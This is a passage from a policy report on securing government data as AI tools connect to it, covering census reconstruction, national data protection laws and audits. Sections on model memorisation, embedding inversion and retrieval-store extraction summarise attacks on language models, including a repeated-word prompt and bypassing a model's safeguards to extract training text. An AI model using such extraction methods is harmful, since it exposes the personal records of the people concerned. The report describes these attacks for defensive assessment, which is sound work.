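This example is the worst case, in which one person might appear in all 100 counts. If the counts cover 100 separate districts, each person affects only one of them, so every count can use the whole budget and the noise has a scale of only 1. Statisticians can also use tighter methods of adding up the losses, which make the noise grow with roughly the square root of the number of counts but leave a tiny chance that the guarantee fails.

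Once the differential privacy budget is used up, the office must stop answering or give up the privacy guarantee. A statistics office can plan a year's tables and divide the budget among them, but an assistant that thousands of staff may ask anything could use it up in a morning. A fixed budget is incompatible with Ellison's promise that a government could ask whatever it liked of its unified data, at least when the people asking aren't entitled to see the records. Differential privacy also doesn't help with casework, because its answers are approximate and an official has to pay the exact amount of a pension.

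### The American census experiment

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a US Census Bureau test of whether an outsider could reconstruct records from its published figures. For that census, the bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about some 309 million people, nearly 500 for each resident. To protect people's privacy, it had swapped some households' locations before calculating the totals, and it relied on the totals to hide individuals.

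Many census blocks have very few residents. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had only one. One published table showed that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Together, the tables revealed his census record, which the Census Bureau would never have published directly.

Reconstructing larger blocks takes software that searches for sets of individual records that would produce all the published totals. For a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records fits. Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables and found a single possible solution for 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could confirm that a solution is the only one without seeing any confidential data. When the researchers left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people in such blocks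 fell to 83 million, so those two sets exposed another 14 million people.

These records have no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to lists that include names, then checked the results against the real census answers. With commercial lists bought around 2010, they correctly identified the person and their race and ethnicity in 41 percent of matches. With an accurate list, which a well-informed attacker might have, they were right in 78 percent.

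Some critics, including Ruggles and Van Riper, argued that the attack was no better than guessing. The bureau's own comparison partly supports them, because assuming that everyone belongs to the most common group in their block gave 46 percent with the commercial lists and 77 percent with the accurate one. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each attaching different identities to the records, so matches based on one of them prove little.

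Abowd and colleagues answer the second objection by calculating how much any two solutions could differ. The records of the 97 million people are the same in every solution, and at most about 20 percent of records nationwide could change. The reply is strong for those 97 million, a third of the population, but weaker for everyone else.

They argue that averages hide the people at risk. In a county that is 97 percent white, anyone can guess that a resident is white, and the guess would be just as good if she had never filled in the form. A breach means learning something that depends on her own answers. They therefore looked at people who were unique in their block by sex and age and whose race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common one, so that guessing the most common group would always be wrong. In blocks with only one solution, the attack inferred the race and ethnicity of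 3.4 million such people with 95 percent accuracy.

I find the reply convincing on whether a leak exists, but the leak affects about 1 percent of the population, and many of them would not regard their race as a secret. The researchers point out that the same method could reveal other answers, which they didn't test, such as whether a child is adopted or an elderly person lives alone.

The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, and some of the results looked odd. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Dwork's article on his blog, and in the comments he agreed that the method can produce precincts with negative numbers of people. A reader pointed to Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York, where the 2020 figures include 17 Native Americans, and nobody outside the bureau can tell whether those people exist.

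### The American ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the US government banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product, under the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The agencies must prefer coarsening (publishing less detail by rounding or grouping) and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers synthetic data and the swapping used in 2010, and responds to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

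It is reasonable to want accuracy, as Kiryas Joel shows. But the brewery example counts against this remedy, because the office had already grouped its figures and the algebra still worked because the totals were exact. Dwork and her co-signatories, who include Abowd, expect the remedy to bring less useful statistics, weaker protection or both, and accuse the government of acting for political reasons. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters find the older methods easier to understand, while many experts fear the loss of detailed local figures.

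That loss may already have begun. The order has indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, a large continuing survey of households, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a briefing from an association of data users. The bureau plans to change the survey's methods gradually by 2029 and to issue a trial release for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

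An agency elsewhere can still choose to add noise. But the dispute is a warning that a minister's order can remove a mathematical safeguard, so a security baseline that relies on one should require a new check if that safeguard is removed.

### What a model remembers

AI systems also leak records through the copies they make, and one of these copies is the model itself. During training, a model sometimes stores a passage because that is the easiest way to predict it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages of its training text word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing training text instead, and about $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorised passages.

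Newer models still memorise training data. In early 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that they got Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, to reproduce about 96 percent of a novel almost word for word after bypassing its safeguards. But copies of a famous novel appear all over the web, and a model is much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data.

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests of membership inference, a weaker kind of leak in which an attacker only tries to find out whether a record was in the training data. Careful tests found that the standard attacks did no better than chance at identifying records from the huge general collections used in initial training, though newer attacks that need more computing are improving. Attacks work markedly better on fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on a smaller collection,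 usually going through it several times.

A ministry that adapts a bought model to its own files is fine-tuning it, so the more worrying results apply. Its files are also repetitive, since a claimant's name, address and number may appear in every monthly update. For some collections, just learning that someone's file was used in training reveals a secret, such as that the person was a patient at an addiction clinic.

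Removing names, as the Foresight team did with its NHS records, helps, but an unusual medical history can still identify a patient. The office can also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model and adds noise at each step. Du and colleagues warn that this can make the model less useful. Google's VaultGemma, a small model released in September 2025, was trained this way from the start, and Google put its usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

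An assessor can test for memorisation before launch. Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019 that developers plant invented secrets in the training data and then try to extract them from the model. If an invented account number comes out, real ones probably can too. Extracting none shows only that those attempts failed. Average results can also hide the few records that the model has memorised most strongly.

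### Search indexes and logs

Retrieval software usually makes a search index by cutting each document into passages and converting each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Because the numbers are unreadable, an administrator might think the index is safe to keep on a less protected server.

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that AI systems use to represent text, can reveal the text itself. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues trained a program to turn embeddings back into text, and it recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words) exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer passages are harder to recover exactly. The attack required access to the model that had produced the embeddings, but in 2025 Rishi Jha, Morris and others translated embeddings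 from an unknown model into those of a known one, and got enough information to infer what the documents were about.

An index of case files needs the same protection as the files. Even after an agency erases a file under a court order, its text remains in the index until someone deletes the passage or rebuilds the index. An outsider may not need to steal the index to get text from it. Du and colleagues describe several methods for extracting text from a private retrieval store by questioning the assistant, including prompt injection.

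Logs are easier to overlook. When an assistant reads a file, its software puts the relevant pages into the prompt, so a log of every prompt also contains those pages. At the rate SkillsFuture Singapore's tool works, a full log would gain material from about 120,000 cases a year. At a ministry with many services, such a log could become an unplanned central store.

Logs can leak sensitive data, but the monitoring team needs them to spot the attacks David C. describes. An agency can reduce this conflict by logging which record the assistant opened instead of its contents, and by keeping full prompts only briefly and limiting access to a few investigators.

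The supplier may hold a second set of logs. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek open to the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. In May 2025 a US court in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and didn't cover customers whose agreements meant OpenAI kept no data. A promise to delete text after 30 days is therefore weaker than an arrangement in which the supplier never stores it.

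### Facts that no agency recorded

In the 1990s Massachusetts released hospital records of its employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20. Both the list and the hospital records gave birth dates, sex and postcodes. Only one voter matched the governor's details, so the two datasets together identified his medical record, though neither did by itself.

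Language models can work from loose text, such as case notes and letters, without the matching columns that Sweeney needed. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 could infer facts such as location and income from people's Reddit posts, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In 2026 Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used models to match pseudonymous online profiles. In one test the models found up to 68 percent of the matches with 90 percent of their answers correct, while the best older method found almost none. Removing names from case notes now protects people much less than it did in the 1990s.

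Inside a government, the same ability can produce facts that no agency holds. For example, a women's refuge may be at a secret address. The housing office knows that several unrelated women have claimed for one building, the schools know that children living there changed schools mid-term, and the police know that some of the mothers reported violent partners. An assistant that can read all three sets of records could identify the building as a refuge. No database contains that fact, so no rule about who may read a given table protects it.

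Some of the material will always be outside the government's control. In *Former Biden official*, Castillo (2026), a former assistant secretary of commerce, worries about an AI agent assembling census figures, property records, voter files and commercial data, and later learning what they reveal together. She was responding to news that OpenAI's agents had collected Census Bureau data with login details found in public code. The Commerce Department says that data was already public, so the case shows agents gathering data but not discovering anything about a particular person.

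### Staff who no longer need to write a query

Government staff have long looked up people's records without a legitimate reason. In Minnesota, 104 officers from 18 agencies searched for Anne Rasmusson, a former police officer, by name and opened her driving licence record a total of 425 times.

An assistant that writes queries also lets staff search by description. A clerk could ask for women under 35 who live alone within a mile of his home, a search that once required a programmer or a purpose-built search screen. Misuse may also be harder to detect and trace. If the assistant queries the database through one shared account, the database log identifies only the assistant, and the monitoring team must find the clerk in a separate log, if one exists. One question that returns 200 women's records may attract less attention than 200 separate lookups.

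It also helps to have the database rules that limit prompt injection, which depend on who is asking and which case is open. The clerk could still abuse the access his job requires, as the Minnesota officers did, so the monitoring team should review descriptive searches as well as lookups by name.

### What an agency can settle before launch

The copies depend mostly on decisions that an agency can make and an assessor can check before any citizen's data moves. The agency can choose not to train on identifiable records, keep the index behind the same controls as the files, set a date for deleting logs, sign a contract under which the supplier stores nothing, and require staff to log in with their own accounts. The rule on training should be the strictest because training is the hardest to undo.

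Leaks through answers depend more on how people use the system. Before launch, the agency can decide which users receive only totals, and limit them to a fixed set of counts with a noise budget. If it lets them ask anything, an assessor can't establish in advance that the answers will be safe, because information leaks through the whole series of questions.

Leaks through linking are the hardest to prevent. An agency can keep the refuge's three sources apart by not letting any one assistant read all three, but it can't foresee what others will publish. The 2010 census tables met the bureau's rules when they were published. The bureau can't withdraw them, and anyone who kept a copy can run the attack with better software each year.

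## Do new data protection laws make governments secure data first?

Most of the governments that lost citizens' data already had security rules, but nobody enforced them. A data protection law could change this, because it usually creates a regulator outside the agency holding the data who can investigate and impose fines. But the law's security duties can take effect years after it passes, and the government may not have appointed anyone to enforce them by then. Whether such a law makes governments secure data before they deploy AI therefore depends on when the duties take effect and when someone can enforce them.

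| Jurisdiction | Law passed | Security duties bind | Working regulator | AI connected to state data | Can a regulator fine the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | August 2023 | May 2027 | None by 14 November 2026 | By January 2026, on a police intelligence grid | Yes, but the government can exempt its own bodies |
| Indonesia | October 2022 | October 2024 | None by the end of 2025 | No clear date; face recognition in a welfare pilot from September 2025 | Unclear, because fines are a share of revenue |
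| Vietnam | Decree in April 2023, law in June 2025 | July 2023 (decree), January 2026 (law) | A department of the police ministry, older than the law | No clear date; national data centre opened in August 2025 | Generally not, for acts that are part of official duties |
| Mexico | 2017, replaced in March 2025 | 2017 | Independent until March 2025, a ministry since | By 2025, in choosing whom to audit for tax | Fines fall on individual officials |
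| European Union | GDPR in April 2016, AI Act in June 2024 | May 2018; AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027 | Yes, in most countries before the GDPR | Before the GDPR in some countries | Each country decides |

The AI dates are the least exact, because governments rarely announce when a tool first reads a register. They cover older pattern-finding software as well as language models.

### India: AI first, security duties in 2027

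India's parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the government published the rules that put it into effect only in mid-November 2025. According to Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*, the provisions on the regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect immediately. Registration of consent managers, companies that let people give and withdraw consent in one place, followed a year later. The rules on data security start only in May 2027. *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025*, a guide from the legal publisher Taxmann, gives the same starting date for the Act's security duty, exemptions and fines.

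From then on, every organisation that controls personal data will have to take "reasonable security safeguards" to prevent a breach. Failing to do so carries the Act's largest fine, up to 2.5 billion rupees (a little under $30 million), according to PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), an explanatory note from the government's press office.

The Data Protection Board of India, which would impose the fine, had no chairperson or members as of 14 November 2026. The government had invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May but had not finalised the appointments, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The rule on consent managers came into force on 13 November, so companies could already apply to the board for registration. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asks whether the board is as ready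 as the companies are.

*Compliance Without Court* (Somani, 2026) calls the result "a compliance architecture assembled in the wrong order". The duties have fixed starting dates, but the board does not. If the board starts late, organisations will have to guess what counts as a reasonable safeguard, because it will not have decided any cases. Citizens will be worse off. The Madhya Pradesh High Court has already told one petitioner to take his complaint to the board, which had no means of receiving it. The Act also bars civil courts from hearing matters assigned to the board, although Somani thinks people could still try consumer law or a company's own grievance officer.

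Somani does not conclude that organisations should wait. A board appointed late could still fine them for what they did after May 2027.

Indian police already use AI on government records. The National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID) lets police and investigators search government and private databases in real time. In December 2025, Vision IAS's *Govt. links intel grid to National Population Register* (2025), a summary of a report in *The Hindu*, described the grid's new link to the population register, which holds details of about 1.19 billion residents, family by family. An AI tool called Gandiva connects suspects across identity, vehicle and licence records. This takes minutes instead of days, according to Insights on India's *NATGRID and the architecture of surveillance* (2026), a study guide for civil service candidates, and state police officers of superintendent rank and above can use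 the grid.

It is unclear whether Gandiva searches the population register, but it was in use on other state databases by January 2026, about sixteen months before the Act's security duty takes effect. The grid may well be secure, and Vision IAS describes it as a secure platform, but the Act gives no outsider the power to check until May 2027.

Even after that date, the security duty may not apply to the grid. Under the text on India Code, the government's online collection of laws, a body that processes data to prevent or investigate an ordinary crime is exempt from most of the Act but not from the security duty. However, the central government can exempt a state body from the whole Act, including the security duty, by naming it in an official notice on grounds such as national security or public order. ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026),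 a law firm's primer, notes that the Act sets no time limit or safeguards for this power. If the government named the bodies that run the grid, they would have no security duty under the Act.

Other state bodies remain subject to the Act, and the board will be able to fine them because the Act's definition of a "person" includes the state. Fines would go into the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account. A fine on a central ministry would therefore return to the central government, though it would still embarrass the minister. A state government would lose the money. The central government also appoints the board's members for renewable two-year terms. The Act describes the board as independent and requires the government to give members a hearing before removing them. ELP still questions whether the exemptions are subject to any outside check, since the government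 that grants them also chooses the regulator.

The Act makes it easier to use AI on benefit records. If a woman gives her details for a maternity scheme, the government can use them to decide whether she qualifies for something else without asking her again, and an AI model is well suited to that kind of search. The state must follow certain standards when it does this, which also take effect in May 2027. DPDP Wiki's *Second Schedule* reproduces them from the official gazette. They begin with a duty to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures".

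Indian agencies do have some obligations in the meantime. Since 2022, the national computer emergency team has required government bodies to report cyber incidents within six hours. This rule helps after a breach, but it doesn't set minimum security standards.

### Indonesia and Vietnam: the regulator inside the government

Indonesia passed its Personal Data Protection Law in October 2022 and gave organisations two years to adapt. The law binds public bodies as well as companies. It leaves the president to set up an enforcement agency that answers to him, but at the end of 2025, more than a year after the transition ended, the agency still did not exist. The communications ministry handled data protection in the meantime. The same ministry was responsible for the temporary national data centre that ransomware disabled in June 2024, four months before the transition ended.

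An Indonesian regulator may not be able to fine a ministry, because the law sets fines at up to 2 percent of annual revenue and a ministry doesn't earn revenue as a business does. Detailed rules could settle the question, but the government had published only a draft. Officials went ahead with new data projects anyway. In September 2025 they began a pilot in Banyuwangi, a district in East Java. Applicants for social assistance there prove their identity by face recognition, and software checks their details against several agencies' records.

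Vietnam avoided the problem of the missing regulator. A government decree imposed security duties from July 2023. The National Assembly passed a full Personal Data Protection Law in June 2025, and it came into force on 1 January 2026. A department of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, enforces both, and it already had staff and powers before the law existed.

But the same ministry runs the national data centre, which opened near Hanoi in August 2025. The centre brings together records from across the government, and officials intend it to support AI. The ministry would therefore be inspecting its own data store. Vietnam's rules on the timing of impact assessments, which are written studies of the risks that a project poses to the people whose data it uses, are also weaker than Europe's. An organisation in Vietnam must file an assessment within 60 days of starting to process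 the data, so it can launch a project before filing.

Weeks after the centre opened, Vietnam had one of its largest known breaches. On 10 September 2025 the authorities received a report of an attack on the Credit Information Center, a body under the central bank that keeps the borrowing histories of most people who have dealt with a bank. Hackers offered for sale what they said were more than 160 million records. Vietnam has about 100 million people, so the figure must include many duplicates or companies, or be exaggerated. Investigators confirmed signs of a theft of personal data but gave no total. The hackers said they had used a known flaw in software so old that its maker no longer issued fixes.

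If the hackers told the truth, they got in through a legacy system. The credit centre was still running that software even though it was already subject to the decree's security duty, which a police department with real powers was responsible for enforcing. The breach is weaker evidence about the new law, which came into force almost four months later. That law caps most fines at 3 billion dong, a little over $100,000. State agencies would generally not pay even that, because Vietnam's rules on administrative penalties exempt them for acts that form part of their official duties.

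### Mexico: a new regulator and then a central platform

Mexico's public bodies have had a legal duty to secure personal data since 2017. The current law, which the Cámara de Diputados (2025), the lower house of Congress, publishes as the *Ley General de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de Sujetos Obligados*, dates from 20 March 2025 and applies to every federal, state and municipal public authority.

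On paper, the law sets a much more detailed baseline than India's. Each authority must list the personal data it holds and the systems that process it, which the US personnel office could not do in 2014. It must also analyse the risks, identify which protections it lacks, write a plan for adding them, and limit users to the access their work requires.

These articles don't require an authority to close the gaps before it runs the system. An authority complies if it knows of a weakness and has a plan to fix it, so in effect it can run the system while it is still closing the gaps.

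The duty to report a breach has a larger gap, because it applies only after an authority has confirmed the breach and begun to review the damage. The authority must then tell the people affected and the supervising body "without any delay". An agency that does not confirm a breach therefore has no duty to notify anyone, however strong the outside evidence. Several of the agencies named in the AI-assisted hacking campaign denied that anyone had broken in.

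Until recently an independent institute, INAI, could have challenged such a denial. A constitutional reform published on 20 December 2024 abolished it along with six other autonomous bodies. *Desempaque normativo y principios para la protección de datos en México* (Pietrasanta, 2025), a report for the digital rights group R3D, describes the dispute over the reform. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said the autonomous bodies cost too much and questioned whether they worked. Critics thought he resented INAI for ordering the release of documents the government wanted to keep secret, including contracts for the spyware Pegasus. The government of his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, says the new arrangement costs 52 percent less and saves more than 500 million pesos a year, but Pietrasanta notes it did not explain the calculation.

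The Secretariat of Anti-Corruption and Good Government, a cabinet ministry, now shares supervision of public bodies with internal control offices. Congress's own comptrollers supervise Congress, and the judiciary's disciplinary body supervises the courts. Such an office belongs to the institution it supervises, even if it is as competent and honest as the US personnel office's inspector general was.

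Four months after the new law, a reform of 16 July 2025 added biometric data, such as fingerprints and a photograph, to the CURP, the 18-character code that every resident has. In the same reform, Congress ordered the government to build a central Single Identity Platform to check the codes and link the registers the federal government can access. The platform's stated purpose is to help find missing people, an urgent problem in Mexico. If someone uses a missing person's code, the platform can alert investigators in real time.

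Ibero's *Lineamientos Plataforma Única de Identidad* (2025), a note from the university's legal service, summarises the platform's security guidelines, which the interior ministry published on 27 November 2025. The guidelines set minimum protections and access rules, and require a record of how people use the platform. The technical manual for the institutions that had to connect was due by 12 January 2026. Mexico therefore wrote a security baseline after creating the platform in law but before most institutions could connect to it, which is a better order than India's. The hacking campaign began in December 2025, before the manual was due, and targeted the kind of records the platform is meant to link.

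In March 2026 a bill in Congress proposed postponing compulsory biometric registration until the government had met certain security conditions. This would have written the strict order into law for collecting biometrics, though not for connecting AI. Congress does not appear to have passed it. In October people were still arguing over the text of the July 2025 reform. *CURP Biométrica* (Aldama, 2026) described an open dispute over whether Article 91 Bis, which the reform added, makes the biometric code compulsory. unomásuno's *Ordena SCJN aplazar fallos sobre CURP biométrica hasta fijar criterio* said that it does, and reported on 22 October that the Supreme Court had ordered judges to hold back their rulings on 145 challenges to the reform until it settled the law.

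In practice, registration has been voluntary and slow. In June 2026, Vanguardia's *CURP Biométrica 2026* (2026) described a voluntary procedure available in some states. In August, officials said at the National Palace that registration was slow, according to *Reportan lento registro en la CURP Biométrica* (Bonilla, 2026). The delay has limited how many fingerprints a thief could steal, but no security check caused it, so it is not evidence that the safeguards have any effect.

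The Supreme Court may also act as a check. In April 2022 it struck down a national register that would have tied every mobile phone line to its owner's biometric data. Pietrasanta explains that the judges accepted the aim of fighting crime but found that less intrusive measures were available and that the register needed an impact assessment. They also held that consent means little when a person must hand over the data to keep a phone. The government can argue that the identity platform has a stronger purpose and published safeguards. But the court can stop a project for breaching privacy without testing whether its database is secure, and its approval wouldn't show that the database is secure.

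The platform is not known to include a language model. But Mexico's tax authority announced in its 2025 plan that it would use machine learning to identify risky taxpayers and find evasion networks, so it was connecting AI to tax records around the time the independent regulator disappeared.

### Europe: assessment before launch

The European Union adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 32 requires public authorities as well as companies to use protections that match the risk, such as encryption, the ability to restore lost data, and regular testing.

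The GDPR also requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and to list the measures that will reduce the risk. If the assessment shows that the risk would remain high despite those measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before it begins. The regulator normally has eight weeks to advise and can forbid the project. Of the five laws, the GDPR comes closest to the strict order. But the organisation judges its own risk, so the regulator may hear only about projects whose owners admit that the risk remains high.

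Regulators have sometimes stopped a public body from using technology. In July 2022 Denmark's regulator banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's laptops and office software in its schools, because the municipality had not properly assessed the risks to pupils' data. The regulator suspended the ban that September while the municipality worked on its documents. The case involved no AI and was mostly about what Google did with the data, but the order was enforceable, and by then the schools depended on the software.

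The data breach at France Travail, France's employment agency, shows how an impact assessment can fail. In early 2024 attackers tricked their way into the accounts of advisers at Cap Emploi, a partner network that helps disabled people find work, and copied the details of jobseekers from the previous 20 years. The agency warned that the theft might affect up to 43 million people.

On 22 January 2026 France's data protection regulator fined the agency 5 million euros. The regulator found that the login checks were too weak, that the logs could not reveal abnormal activity, and that Cap Emploi advisers could see the files of people they were not helping. Before launch, the agency had identified most of the right protections in its own impact assessment but had not put them in place. The regulator also ordered it to prove that it had fixed the problems, with a further penalty of 5,000 euros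 for each day of delay.

The agency paid half the maximum fine of 10 million euros for such a failure by a public body of this kind. The money went into the French state's budget, much as an Indian fine would return to the government.

The French regulator could not have fined the tax authority for the thefts of 2026. The GDPR lets each country decide whether its regulator may fine public authorities. French law allows fines on separate public bodies such as France Travail but not on the state itself, and the tax authority is part of a ministry. The regulator can reprimand the tax authority or order it to change its systems. German federal law generally rules out fines on public authorities. The Netherlands allows them, and in April 2022 its regulator fined the Dutch tax administration 3.7 million euros over a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters, partly because too many people had access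 to it.

Compensation claims may worry a finance ministry more than a fine. After a hacker stole the data of several million people from Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019, the regulator fined the agency 5.1 million leva, about 2.6 million euros. Some of the victims sued. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the agency has to show that its security was adequate, although a breach alone does not prove that it wasn't. The court also ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Even small awards would add up to a large sum if millions of people claimed them.

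### The AI Act's duty and its postponement

The GDPR protects personal data in any system. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, adds a duty aimed at attacks on AI itself. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses to change their behavior or output. The attacks it lists include tampering with training data and using inputs designed to make a model err. Such inputs would seem to include a letter with hidden instructions. The high-risk list covers many systems that help officials decide who receives public benefits, and some used in policing, migration and border control.

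These duties were to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission had argued for the delay because the technical standards that developers need to show compliance were late. That argument is reasonable, because a duty to be secure is hard to meet, and harder to check, without written standards for what satisfies it.

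Citizens' records still have legal protection during the delay. The GDPR's security duty applies when an agency connects a language model to its files, and it covers any risks the connection adds. The agency must also assess a high-risk project before starting it. Until December 2027, however, assessors will have no specific requirement for AI to apply.

As adopted, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring a high-risk system into line if it was already in use when the duties began, unless its design changed significantly before then. This rewards launching early over waiting until a system meets the standard, because an agency that launches shortly before the duties begin gets more than two extra years to comply.

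### Do such laws reduce breaches?

Researchers have mostly studied American laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used differences in when states passed these laws to estimate that they reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent on average. That reduction may have come from victims who acted on the warning, such as by freezing their credit, rather than from better security.

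Murciano-Goroff (2019) looked directly for better security by studying the age of the web server software used by more than 200,000 American organisations. Companies covered by California's pioneering law ran slightly newer software than the others, so the law seems to have made little difference. Software age is only a rough sign of poor security, but attackers do exploit outdated software.

The closest evidence on security baselines comes from a study of hospitals. The US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records if they attested to meeting certain standards, including a review of their security risks. Kwon and Johnson (2018) found that the hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first, then fell over the longer term. A single check seems to have improved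 protection against attackers for a short time.

The GDPR may have reduced the amount of data that thieves can steal. Demirer and colleagues (2024) compared the cloud computing records of European and American firms and estimated that the law led the European firms to store about a quarter less data. Governments will largely miss this benefit because they can't delete a population register the way a company can delete old customer files.

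The number of reported breaches doesn't settle whether these laws improve security. The GDPR requires organisations to report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours, and the law firm DLA Piper counted more than 400 reports a day across Europe in its survey published in January 2026, a higher rate than the year before. The increase may mean that security got worse or that more organisations are obeying the duty to report. A country with no working regulator would have far fewer reports, even if its data were no more secure.

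None of these studies measured national registers. A minister who expects a new law to protect those registers is relying mainly on the threat of punishment, which is weak where the regulator can't fine the state or has no members.

### The case for phasing in the duties

Governments have a reasonable case for delaying the duties. PIB says India's eighteen-month delay gives organisations time to adjust their systems, and the government had received 6,915 comments on the draft rules. The GDPR and Indonesia's law each allowed two years. An agency can't encrypt a 30-year-old benefits system in a week, and managers facing an impossible deadline may sign paperwork just to satisfy inspectors, as the American personnel office did when it rushed to renew its lapsed approvals.

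The argument depends on agencies using the time, and Indonesia's did not use it well. When ransomware hit the data centre in June 2024, twenty months of the two-year transition had passed, and many agencies still had no backups. A transition works better if agencies have to meet smaller targets along the way. A government could require them to list their systems within six months and put strong logins on the most sensitive ones within a year. India's timetable has no such steps for data security, so an agency that does nothing until May 2027 breaks no rule in the Act.

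Legacy systems are also a poor reason to delay security for new connections. Engineers building an AI tool choose its database account, logs and permissions from the start, so they have no old design to work around. A data protection law could treat new and old systems differently, as the US smart-card rule did, by giving the old database a transition period but applying all duties to any AI from the first day it reads the records. India's Act makes no such distinction and gives Gandiva the same eighteen months to comply as the oldest registers.

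## In what order did Britain and the United States proceed?

Britain and the United States could both have insisted on secure systems without a new law. Britain kept the GDPR's security duty when it left the European Union, and American agencies had to approve the security of their systems long before language models existed. Both governments already had official evidence that many of their older systems were weak when they began rapidly expanding AI in early 2025.

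### Britain's AI plan and its auditors' warning

On 13 January 2025 the British government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which it had commissioned from Matt Clifford, a technology investor. Ministers accepted nearly all of his 50 recommendations. He wanted public services to look for promising AI tools, pilot them and quickly spread the ones that worked, a method he called "scan, pilot, scale". He also wanted a National Data Library to open public data to researchers and companies, beginning with at least five valuable datasets. He advised ministers to consider privacy and national security when choosing the data, but he did not require a security test before any stage.

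Sixteen days later the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported on the security of the same departments. According to its *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, independent assessors examined 58 critical government systems in 2024 and found significant gaps in their defences. Departments were also running at least 228 legacy systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were. One in three cyber security posts was vacant or held by a temporary worker.

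The National Audit Office's full report, *Government cyber resilience* (2025), lists the basic protections that were weakest across departments, including tracking equipment and software, watching for intruders, and planning how to respond to an attack. The US personnel office was weak at the first two before its 2015 breach.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* reported that 28 percent of the 228 legacy systems, or about 64, were "red-rated", the highest-risk category. The government separately estimates that 28 percent of all its technology is legacy, but that figure doesn't show how many legacy systems hold personal records.

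In 2022 the government promised to harden its critical functions against attack by 2025, but auditors found that it would miss the target, as Trendall (2025) reported in *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns*. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that old technology and poor data were holding back the government's plans for AI, and found that 21 of the 72 highest-risk legacy systems still had no money for repairs.

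If security had strictly come before deployment, ministers could have used that finding to hold back new AI projects in a department until it had paid for its share of the 21 repairs. Instead, the AI pilots and the repairs ran on separate timetables.

In April 2025 the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for people who can't afford them, discovered an intrusion into its online services. In May it found that the attackers had downloaded a large amount of applicants' data going back to 2010, including criminal histories and financial details. The justice ministry blamed years of neglect of the agency's old systems. No AI tool was reported to be involved.

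### A security plan that begins with an admission

The UK government published its response to the audit on 6 January 2026, almost a year after the AI plan. The Record, in *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset*, called it an unusually candid admission. The 2022 strategy had set a second target, for every government organisation to be resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. In the *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), ministers conceded that this was "not achievable" by that date.

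That target was fairly modest because it covered only known weaknesses, such as software flaws with a published patch. The Mexican agencies lost data through flaws of this kind. Ministers also accepted that responsibility for cyber risk was unclear at every level of government.

The British government created a Government Cyber Unit with more than £210 million to direct departments from the centre. By April 2027 the unit is to set "clear targets and standards" for government organisations and build its own services. By April 2029 departments are to be carrying out costed improvement plans. If the unit keeps to this timetable, it will set the targets up to 27 months after the AI plan.

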